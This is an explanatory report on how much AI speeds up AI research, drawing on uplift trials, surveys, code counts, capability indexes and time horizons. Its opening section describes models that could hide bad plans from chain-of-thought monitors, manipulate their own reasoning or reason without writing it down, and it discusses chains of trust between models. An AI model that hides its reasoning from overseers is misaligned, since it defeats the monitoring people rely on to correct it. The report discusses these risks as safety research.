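Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI will increasingly drive its own development, and doubts that safeguards will keep pace by default. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. He also warns that OpenAI is gradually losing one of its most important ways of checking models.

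Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI has tried not to reward or penalise the content of these steps, so that training gives a model no direct reason to hide a bad plan. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more of it without writing it down. Agents may therefore produce longer logs than people do, but those logs may become less informative about why the agents acted.

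Pachocki hopes that better training and monitors with access to a model's internal activity can solve part of this problem. He notes that progress on alignment has often come from general progress in AI, and says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. He wants to automate alignment research, but he wants companies to slow down when they lack confidence in their safeguards. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

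Pachocki also argues that the best reason to train much smarter models quickly is to defend against dangerous AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI by building more powerful AI. The plan is less circular if developers start with a model they have good reason to trust, use it to check a slightly more capable one, and then use that model to check the next. But that trust has to be justified at every step. If each safety assessment has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is only about 60%.

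Slowing down would give developers time to make each assessment more reliable before they depend on the next model. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck for AI progress. If companies did wait for that confidence, better automated checking would also let them build faster.

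## How much more do researchers produce with AI?

The urgency of better safeguards depends partly on how much AI already adds to developers' research. Estimates of researcher uplift range from just over 0.8, which would mean that AI slows people down, to about 12. The lowest estimate is from early 2025 and the highest is from October 2026, and models improved enormously in between. But estimates from the same few months also differ several-fold, mostly because they measure different things.

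### The trial that became hard to repeat

METR ran the best-known experiment between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers described each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI for it, and they recorded how long it took. If the developers had chosen when to use AI, they would probably have used it on the tasks that suited it best, which would have made it look more useful than it was.

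In METR's (2026) summary of the result, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. They used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so the slowdown does not show how AI affects speed now. Their misjudgement still matters because many later estimates depend on people's impressions of their own speed.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the newcomers 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown. METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did told METR they were holding back some tasks. One developer finished none of the tasks that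 METR assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

One participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take four hours each by hand and 3.6 hours with AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 34.4, a speed-up of about 1.6. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured speed-up is only 1.1.

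Agents also made time harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and struggled to say how long either task had taken.

The other designs METR has considered also have problems. If it set everyone the same tasks, developers would no longer be doing their real work. If it assigned each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, nobody could hold back individual tasks, but the people who depend most on AI would be even less likely to sign up. Their reluctance suggests that AI had become more useful by early 2026, and METR thinks so too, but it isn't proof, because the first group of developers was wrong about AI's effect.

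METR (2026) also tried a cheaper method that needs no trial. It used a language model to estimate, from 5,305 transcripts, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the work without AI. The transcripts came from sessions in which seven METR staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. The estimated times were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time people actually spent. METR's researcher treats this as a soft upper bound and thinks the true gain in productivity is substantially lower. The transcripts cover only work for which people chose to use the agent, and some of it may not have been worth doing by hand.

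### Speed and value

A person can work much faster without producing much more of value. METR asked about speed and value separately in a survey of 349 technical workers, run between February and April 2026 and published in May. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three ways, such as how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times the value without AI.

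Suppose a researcher used to do eight hours of core work a day. With AI, six hours of core work now produce what used to take nine. In the other two hours, the researcher builds an interactive dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand but is worth only as much as three hours of the old core work. The day's output would have taken 29 hours without AI, so the researcher is 3.6 times as fast. But that output is worth only 12 hours of the old core work, so the researcher produces 1.5 times as much value. The dashboard inflates the speed figure, but the researcher was right to build it, since those two hours produced as much value per hour as the core work did.

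Value is closer to what researcher uplift is supposed to measure, but people find it harder to judge. Two of METR's value questions should have produced roughly equivalent answers but didn't. METR also examined seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also be unrepresentative.

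On one of the value questions, the median respondent reported an uplift of 2 for March 2026 and remembered an uplift of 1.3 for March 2025. March 2025 was in the middle of the period when AI was slowing down the developers in METR's trial. Both findings could be right, because the people and tasks were different, but the respondents would also have given these answers if they had overestimated how much AI helped them, as the developers did.

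### Counting what people produce

Company records measure output without relying on anyone's memory. Engineers at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so they have little reason to pad their work. It still thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because the figure measures the quantity of code but not its quality.

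Counts of this kind have risen widely. GitHub, the site where most programmers store their code, recorded about one billion saved changes in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. That is roughly 14 times the 2025 rate, but it doesn't mean programmers became 14 times as productive.

He and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, but developers could meet that target by splitting one change into two, so the doubling alone is weak evidence that they produced more. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is better evidence that they weren't submitting a lot of broken code.

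AI seems to increase coding much more than it increases the software that reaches users. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Developers may have used some of the extra code to improve each release, but much of it apparently never reached users.

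### From eight times the code to an estimate of uplift

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR, one of the researchers behind *Catastrophic Goodhart*, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about uplift. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job. The simplest economic model for combining two kinds of work, known as Cobb-Douglas, is

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code and N is the amount of everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. The exponent β is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. Kwa set it at one half, and assumed that AI doesn't help with the rest of the job. If C grows eightfold and N stays the same, output grows by

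8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

Cobb-Douglas assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. Kwa then let the elasticity, σ, vary. If AI makes each hour of coding g times as productive, and researchers divide their time in the best possible way, the uplift U and the growth in code M are

U = (βg^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Anthropic's figures include M but not g, so Kwa calculated the value of g needed to get eight times as much code at each elasticity.

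| Elasticity | Speed-up of each coding hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because the other two columns move in opposite directions. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend the time saved by faster coding on other work. They would produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce that much code.

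The estimate's low sensitivity to the elasticity is also partly luck. For small changes in the elasticity around 1, the effect on the estimate is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. Anthropic's eightfold increase happens to be close to that. If code had grown 100-fold, the same formulas would give an uplift of about 3.8 at an elasticity of 0.5, 10 at 1 and 26 at 2.

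The table also makes very low elasticities look unlikely, since few people would believe that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time on code. If the elasticity were zero, code output could at most double, however fast coding became. The earlier example of a researcher who codes for 16 hours of a 40-hour week gave an uplift of at most 1.7 because it assumed a fixed mix of work. Researchers with a fixed mix couldn't have produced eight times as much code.

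The share of time that researchers used to spend coding affects the estimate far more than the elasticity does. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, but acknowledges substantial uncertainty about it. The Cobb-Douglas estimate falls to 2.3 if the true share was 40%, and to 1.9 if it was 30%.

### What the extra code is worth

In all these figures, a line of code from 2026 counts the same as a line from 2024. AI probably speeds up writing unimportant code more than writing important code, such as the code that controls a large experiment. Kwa modelled this by assuming that the speedup for important code is the cube root of the speedup for unimportant code, so if AI makes unimportant code 27 times as fast to write, it makes important code only three times as fast. The uplift is then between 2.3 and 2.7, depending on how much of the old code was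 unimportant.

AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, which Kwa calls a sketchy central estimate, the eightfold increase shrinks to a factor of about 4.4. Together with the adjustment for unimportant code, this gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

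Kwa doubts that wordiness could account for much more than that. At the end of 2025, AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code, and output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output then rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after, though the newer models did not seem much wordier than the older ones. However, researchers who produce code very quickly may no longer have time to read it, which could let it grow even longer.

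Some of the code may be new but hardly matter. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to diagram how all of a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Researchers may also write more code than they should because working with AI is fun. The formulas assume that researchers divide their time sensibly, so they would overstate the value of code written for enjoyment.

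Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. The uplift could be higher because AI also helps with other work. If AI made the rest of the job 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. Kwa presents all of this as personal opinion and notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

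Nate Rush, also at METR, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single measure. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave only about 2.5 times as much real code. The Cobb-Douglas estimate would then be 1.6. Rush also questions which employees the eightfold figure covers. Anthropic divides its code by the number of people who contributed any in the past year, so the average could change when different kinds of staff start or stop coding.

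Demirer and colleagues' findings also suggest a low figure. If 2.8 times the coding activity yields 1.3 times the releases, the exponent in Kwa's formula should be about 0.25, and eight times the code would mean an uplift of about 1.7. The comparison is rough because releases are a crude measure of output and most software developers don't do AI research.

### From one researcher to a whole company

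Kwa estimates serial uplift, which is how many times faster every researcher would have to work without AI to match the benefit of having it. Such a speedup is usually more useful than increasing the number of researchers by the same factor, because a larger group has to coordinate and sometimes duplicates work.

To get from uplift to the overall speed-up, Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

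overall speed-up = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers 2.83 times as productive but does not increase compute, the overall speed-up is 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. To double the pace of progress, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive.

These exponents also assume an elasticity of 1 between labour and compute, but nobody has measured that elasticity convincingly. If it is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weight, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.5.

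The difference between uplift and overall speed-up could explain why Anthropic's assessment sounded lower than Kwa's. In April 2026, the company wrote that the acceleration from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace. An uplift of 2.83 and a speed-up of 1.77 would roughly fit that description.

Kwa does not find this reassuring, because a company's compute can grow at the same time, and that growth doesn't count as acceleration from AI. If compute grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast. A company watching only for a doubling due to AI would only just have seen one.

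### What staff report

The simplest way to estimate uplift is to ask the researchers. In a March 2026 poll, Anthropic asked staff to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was fourfold. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on even without AI, which should have excluded projects like the 20-hour dashboard. But METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys still think of the tasks they now do, including those they took on only because AI made them easy.

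In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research complains that the public can't tell what the fourfold figure means. Redwood considers careful surveys one of the best ways to measure uplift, especially from models that only the company can use, so it wants better questions rather than fewer surveys. METR (2026) similarly criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions in an earlier staff survey that Anthropic cited in its February risk report, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

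The fourfold figure is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's other statements. By Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold uplift would make progress 2.1 times as fast, but a month after the poll the company said progress was going much less than twice as fast. Either the staff overestimated their uplift or labour matters less to progress than the formula assumes.

In informal Slack polls in October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for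 the company. A 12-fold gain in individual productivity would imply an overall speed-up of 3.9 times, whereas METR's own estimate for October, based mainly on benchmark scores, was about 2.

A reported doubling in a few months is more trustworthy than the reported level only if the bias in researchers' estimates stays constant and so cancels out. The bias may be changing, because researchers have to compare their work with what they would do without AI, and fewer of them remember what working without AI is like. One Anthropic employee said in the spring that it had been about five months since they last wrote any code themselves.

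### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

OpenAI has estimated how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the rate at which agents succeeded without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

An agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks can save a researcher a lot of time or none, depending on how long it takes to brief the agent and check its work. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and briefing and checking take half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand. At a success rate of 23%, delegating takes 2.8 hours on average, which is hardly worth it. At 46%, it takes 2.1 hours. But if briefing and checking take an hour and a half, delegating takes 3.1 hours even at the higher rate, which is longer than doing the task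 by hand.

Failed attempts aren't always wasted, because a researcher can often step in and correct the agent. OpenAI's September figures included successes with human help, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention.

Researchers choose what to delegate, so the average success rate can change even if the agents stay the same. Suppose researchers only ask agents to monitor training runs, which they do successfully 79% of the time, and to write code that serves models to users, which they do successfully 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to three-fifths, the average rises from 36% to 57% even though the agents haven't improved. The average can also understate improvement, because researchers who trust an agent more may give it harder problems.

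Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while extrapolations from METR's time-horizon tests suggest tasks more than 30 times as long. His OpenAI figure already allows for vague or impossible requests. His results are a good reason not to treat a benchmark time horizon as the length of job a researcher can safely hand over. But 80% is a demanding standard, and an agent that succeeds half the time can still be worth using if its failures are easy to spot.

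OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000 a day in October. Infobae reports that agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. More than a tenth of researchers ran at least 16 agents at once, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

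These are measures of effort, so an agent working on an idea that won't succeed can add as much to them as one that makes a discovery. Other data reflect results a little more closely. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record high in August, although OpenAI also had much more compute than a year earlier. Attendance fell at several teams' regular sessions for helping colleagues fix broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

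OpenAI asked 101 of its staff what their team would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If a team with agents and 60% of its people would do as well as the full team without agents, the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, giving up 30% of compute implies an uplift of only about 1.3.

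Both figures are well below what Anthropic's staff reported, but they may be too low. A team would presumably lose its least productive members first, and people may not have named the most they would give up. The trade was also hypothetical. In another poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a 2024 model plus the help of a mid-career engineer. If each researcher would choose the model over an extra colleague, the uplift may be closer to 2, though an engineer who needs briefing is worth less than a second researcher.

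People still contributed most of the important ideas. OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with every core idea they named for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though one of the pretraining researchers who had worked with Codex credited it with key insights. Agents can also help people find good ideas by making it faster to rule out bad ones. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that researchers could test experimental tools in one day instead of several. One pretraining researcher thought they were still better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

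### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Result | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | Tasks took 19% longer (early 2025) | The effect of AI on the time people take over their own tasks | The effect of later models, or on people who won't work without AI |
| METR's survey | 3 times the speed, 1.4 to 2 times the value (early 2026) | That people's speed can rise much more than the value they think they produce | Whether their impressions are right |
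| Merged code at Anthropic | 8 times as much (spring 2026) | That staff work very differently from before | How much of the code is useful |
| Kwa's inference | About 2.5 (spring 2026) | What uplift the code implies if people use their time well | Whether they do, or how much they used to code |
| Staff estimates at Anthropic | 4 (March 2026), 12 (October 2026) | That staff see large and growing gains | The size of the gains |
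| Unaided success at OpenAI | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks (October 2026) | Which delegated work agents can finish alone | The time saved, or success on work nobody delegates |
| What staff at OpenAI would trade | 40% of headcount or 30% of compute (autumn 2026) | Roughly what agents are worth to a team | What the team would really do without them |

The estimates that try to account for the value of the work mostly fall between about 1.3 and 3, well below the speed figures and the code counts. They come from different companies and different months, and models improved quickly during the year, so the best models may have exceeded that range by October. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 1.5 to 3 would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.25 to 1.8, which is a large gain but far below 12.

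A company could narrow this range by taking agents away from some of its staff. METR suggests doing this in future surveys by asking people what they would accept in return for giving up AI for a month and then, with some probability, removing it. It also recommends asking managers how much value their teams produce, since managers may judge it less generously than the people doing the work.

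## Are the models themselves improving faster?

Surveys and code counts describe how people work inside a company. If AI is speeding up research, the models should also be improving faster than before. To check this, researchers need a scale for comparing models from different years.

### Combining benchmarks into one score

A single benchmark is only useful for a while. Early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%, and at either end the scores reveal little about which model is better. A capability index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining many benchmarks together. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the ECI's formula:

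score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The S-shaped curve is the same one used earlier to turn reward scores into preferences. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the two models are three units apart.

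Epoch AI estimates C, D and α by finding the values that best fit all the known scores for about 200 models and 50 benchmarks. Most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks, but the method can still put an old model and a new one on the same scale if enough models in between share some benchmarks with each of them.

The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then changed the scale, which made the score 150.

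Researchers measure the pace of progress by plotting each model's score against its date and fitting a straight line, whose slope is in points per year. To look for acceleration, they can let the line bend at some date and compare the slopes before and after it. The result depends on which models they include, where they put the bend and how they date the models. For example, suppose models are normally released two months after training ends. If researchers dated public models by release but the newest, unreleased ones by the end of training, 14 months of progress between a public model and an unreleased one would appear to have taken 12.

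Epoch AI tested whether a straight line fit the data adequately by fitting several curves to part of the data and checking how well each predicted the rest. On data from 2023 onwards, three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit used one line for reasoning models and another for other models, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the rate precisely.

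Lewis dates this bend to the middle of 2024, when AI did much less of the research than it does now. A new kind of model can therefore make the line steeper without much help from automated research, so a second bend alone would not be enough to identify its cause.

### A jump or a steeper line

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, which lets it include models that only the company can use. It estimates that the old trend was a gain of about 13.6 points a year, and that Claude Opus 4.7 was close to that trend. It puts Claude Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the trend, or roughly five months ahead of it.

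This was only one model, and it may have been unusually large. In May, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview was not far off the trend on Epoch AI's index, the ECI. Anthropic might also do more to improve its scores on the benchmarks it uses internally, which would make its models look better on its own index than on the ECI.

A single model isn't enough to distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting increase in the rate of progress. The table compares the two, assuming that the old trend would have continued at 13.6 points a year from October 2025. The jump adds 5.8 points once, within the first six months, while the lasting increase makes progress 1.9 times as fast.

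| Months after October 2025 | Old trend | One jump of 5.8 points | 1.9 times the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.8 | 12.6 | 12.9 |
| 12 | 13.6 | 19.4 | 25.8 |
| 18 | 20.4 | 26.2 | 38.8 |

In April 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared, the two explanations predicted almost the same score. By October, their predictions were more than six points apart. A jump would also make the estimated acceleration, measured from October 2025 to the latest model, fall from 1.9 after six months to 1.4 after a year.

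The published estimates rose instead. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated at least 1.5 in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in a later system card for a Haiku model. Adding newer internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single step at Mythos Preview, but that the internal models rule this out.

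### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The figure of 1.9 comes from METR, whose staff investigated Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They had much more evidence than the index alone. Anthropic gave them benchmark results for internal models, records of how efficient its algorithms had become, and figures for headcount, code, spending on agents and the compute used in different kinds of training. They also saw staff surveys and internal documents about research that agents had done by themselves. They held about 15 interviews with key staff and met often with two Anthropic researchers who specialised in measuring the acceleration. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

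The Indian Express reports that the models included three unreleased ones, known to METR as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Scores on the AECI had risen nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as they had before. METR's central estimate of the ratio was 1.9, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. A single jump like the one in the table would have produced a figure near the bottom of that interval, so it is a possible but poor explanation for the faster rise.

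METR's overall judgement was that the pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but that the true factor could easily be 1.3 or 3. This is less precise than the confidence interval suggests, because the interval covers the noise in the scores but not the possibility that the index is a poor measure of what matters.

Most of METR's team changed their minds to reach this conclusion. They had expected ideas to become harder to find and progress to depend heavily on compute, so a marked acceleration would have required a remarkable increase in something else. Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for the overall speed-up appeared earlier, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The change deserves some weight because it went against METR's expectations, but Anthropic's redactions prevent others from retracing the reasoning behind it.

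METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's training runs were already growing before October 2025, and that growth had contributed to the old trend. Compute could explain the steeper trend only if it had started growing faster, and METR had the figures to check whether it had.

Money could still be an explanation, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and researchers. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. They did not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

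METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration in October to AI, though it accepted that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, that requires an uplift of about 2.7 per researcher. This is close to the 2.5 that Kwa inferred from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced in the spring, and far below the 12 they reported in October.

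The agreement is encouraging, but it depends heavily on the acceleration estimate. If AI's share is still 80%, a true acceleration of 1.3 gives an uplift of about 1.5, and a true acceleration of 3 gives an uplift of nearly 6. The calculation also leaves out the help AI was already providing in the earlier period.

Staff told METR that AI was mainly speeding up research by assisting people, although there were signs that agents would soon contribute more on their own. METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding is evidence against the view that compute is already holding Anthropic back, but it is little help in predicting what would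 happen if researchers became 30 times as productive.

uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's summary, includes METR's own reasons for doubting the estimate. It could be too low because some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently, and because agents were taking over more of the research. Scores on the AECI had also sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical impact.

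The estimate could be too high because the AECI focuses on tasks that are easy to verify, and because METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Naam thinks much of the acceleration visible in public data came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. A slow baseline would inflate the ratio. If Anthropic's normal rate were 16 points a year instead of 13.6, the same recent progress would be about 1.6 times normal.

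Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He said AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

### The trend at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents, so they should be seeing a similar acceleration if automation is the main cause. The company's own version of the ECI shows a much smaller one. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 1.2 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured across the field since late 2024.

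An average over more than a year could hide a recent change. Suppose OpenAI's progress continued at 14 points a year for the first eight months of a 15-month period. Progress in the last seven months would then have to run at about 19 points a year, nearly 1.4 times the earlier rate, for the average to reach 16.4. That would still be well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic. OpenAI was already near the frontier in 2025, so we would expect this difference if some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up. The difference could also mean that Anthropic has automated its research more effectively.

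Another measure, perplexity, shows a much sharper change at OpenAI. Its logarithm is the loss that engineers track during pretraining, so lower is better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that log-perplexity on OpenAI's main evaluation set was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model scored about 0.76 and, after an upgrade, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

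Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then began to improve quickly. During those years the models became far more capable, largely through better training after pretraining. Someone who looked only at perplexity would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped.

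OpenAI says its loss curve accelerated steeply in 2026, but attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation. The shape of the curve is uncertain. OpenAI tested the models on a fairly small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into fragments. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz considers this possible but unlikely.

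### Work that is easy to check

An index can only include work that somebody knows how to score. Most benchmarks use tasks whose answers a computer can check, which are also the tasks that suit reinforcement learning best. Models could therefore be improving twice as fast on the index while improving much more slowly at choosing a research direction.

METR included more tasks that require judgement in its November 2026 update. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to assess. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of these tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

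In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest ECI scores.

These results show how good models are, but not how quickly they are improving. If no model can design a useful test, the success rate stays at zero no matter how fast the models are improving. To measure the pace, researchers would need to use partial scores or easier versions of the same work, and repeat the tests on several generations of models.

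Naam argues from OpenAI's records of delegated research that between June and October, the length of task that agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than benchmark extrapolations predicted. Comparing growth rates is a better test of acceleration than comparing levels, because a constant gap between benchmarks and real work would leave the growth rate unchanged. But the agents' progress will look slower than it is if researchers have started to delegate harder tasks of the same length.

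### Time horizons and their ceiling

Time horizons seem to avoid the index's arbitrary units, because they are in minutes and hours. To estimate the first ones, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and then tested the models on them. The estimate uses the same kind of curve as the ECI:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(log h − log t)))

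Here t is how long the task takes people and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. As tasks get longer, the chance falls at a rate that depends on α.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the growth from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and three hours for GPT-5. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, from two months earlier.

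By then, METR was running out of hard tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs many tasks that the model fails and many that it completes. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

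The human completion times for long tasks were also uncertain. METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, and had estimated the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new results for public models, published on 20 November, from a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could now complete tasks that take people about a working week. The length of the tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

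Progress on METR's measure accelerates only if the doubling time gets shorter. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate, however fast, forms a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart. The doubling time was about seven months in METR's original data for 2019 to 2025, so 3.6 months would be nearly twice as fast. But it had already fallen to about four months before the November update, and going from 4 to 3.6 months is a speedup of only about 1.1 times.

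Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, which allows a rough comparison with the indexes. If the 50% horizon behaves similarly, doubling every 3.6 months is about 17 points a year, almost the same as OpenAI's 16.4. Anthropic's recent rate of about 26 points a year (1.9 times 13.6) would imply a doubling about every 2.3 months. The public time horizons therefore look more like OpenAI's trend than Anthropic's, but they leave out Anthropic's unreleased models, which account for much of the evidence of acceleration.

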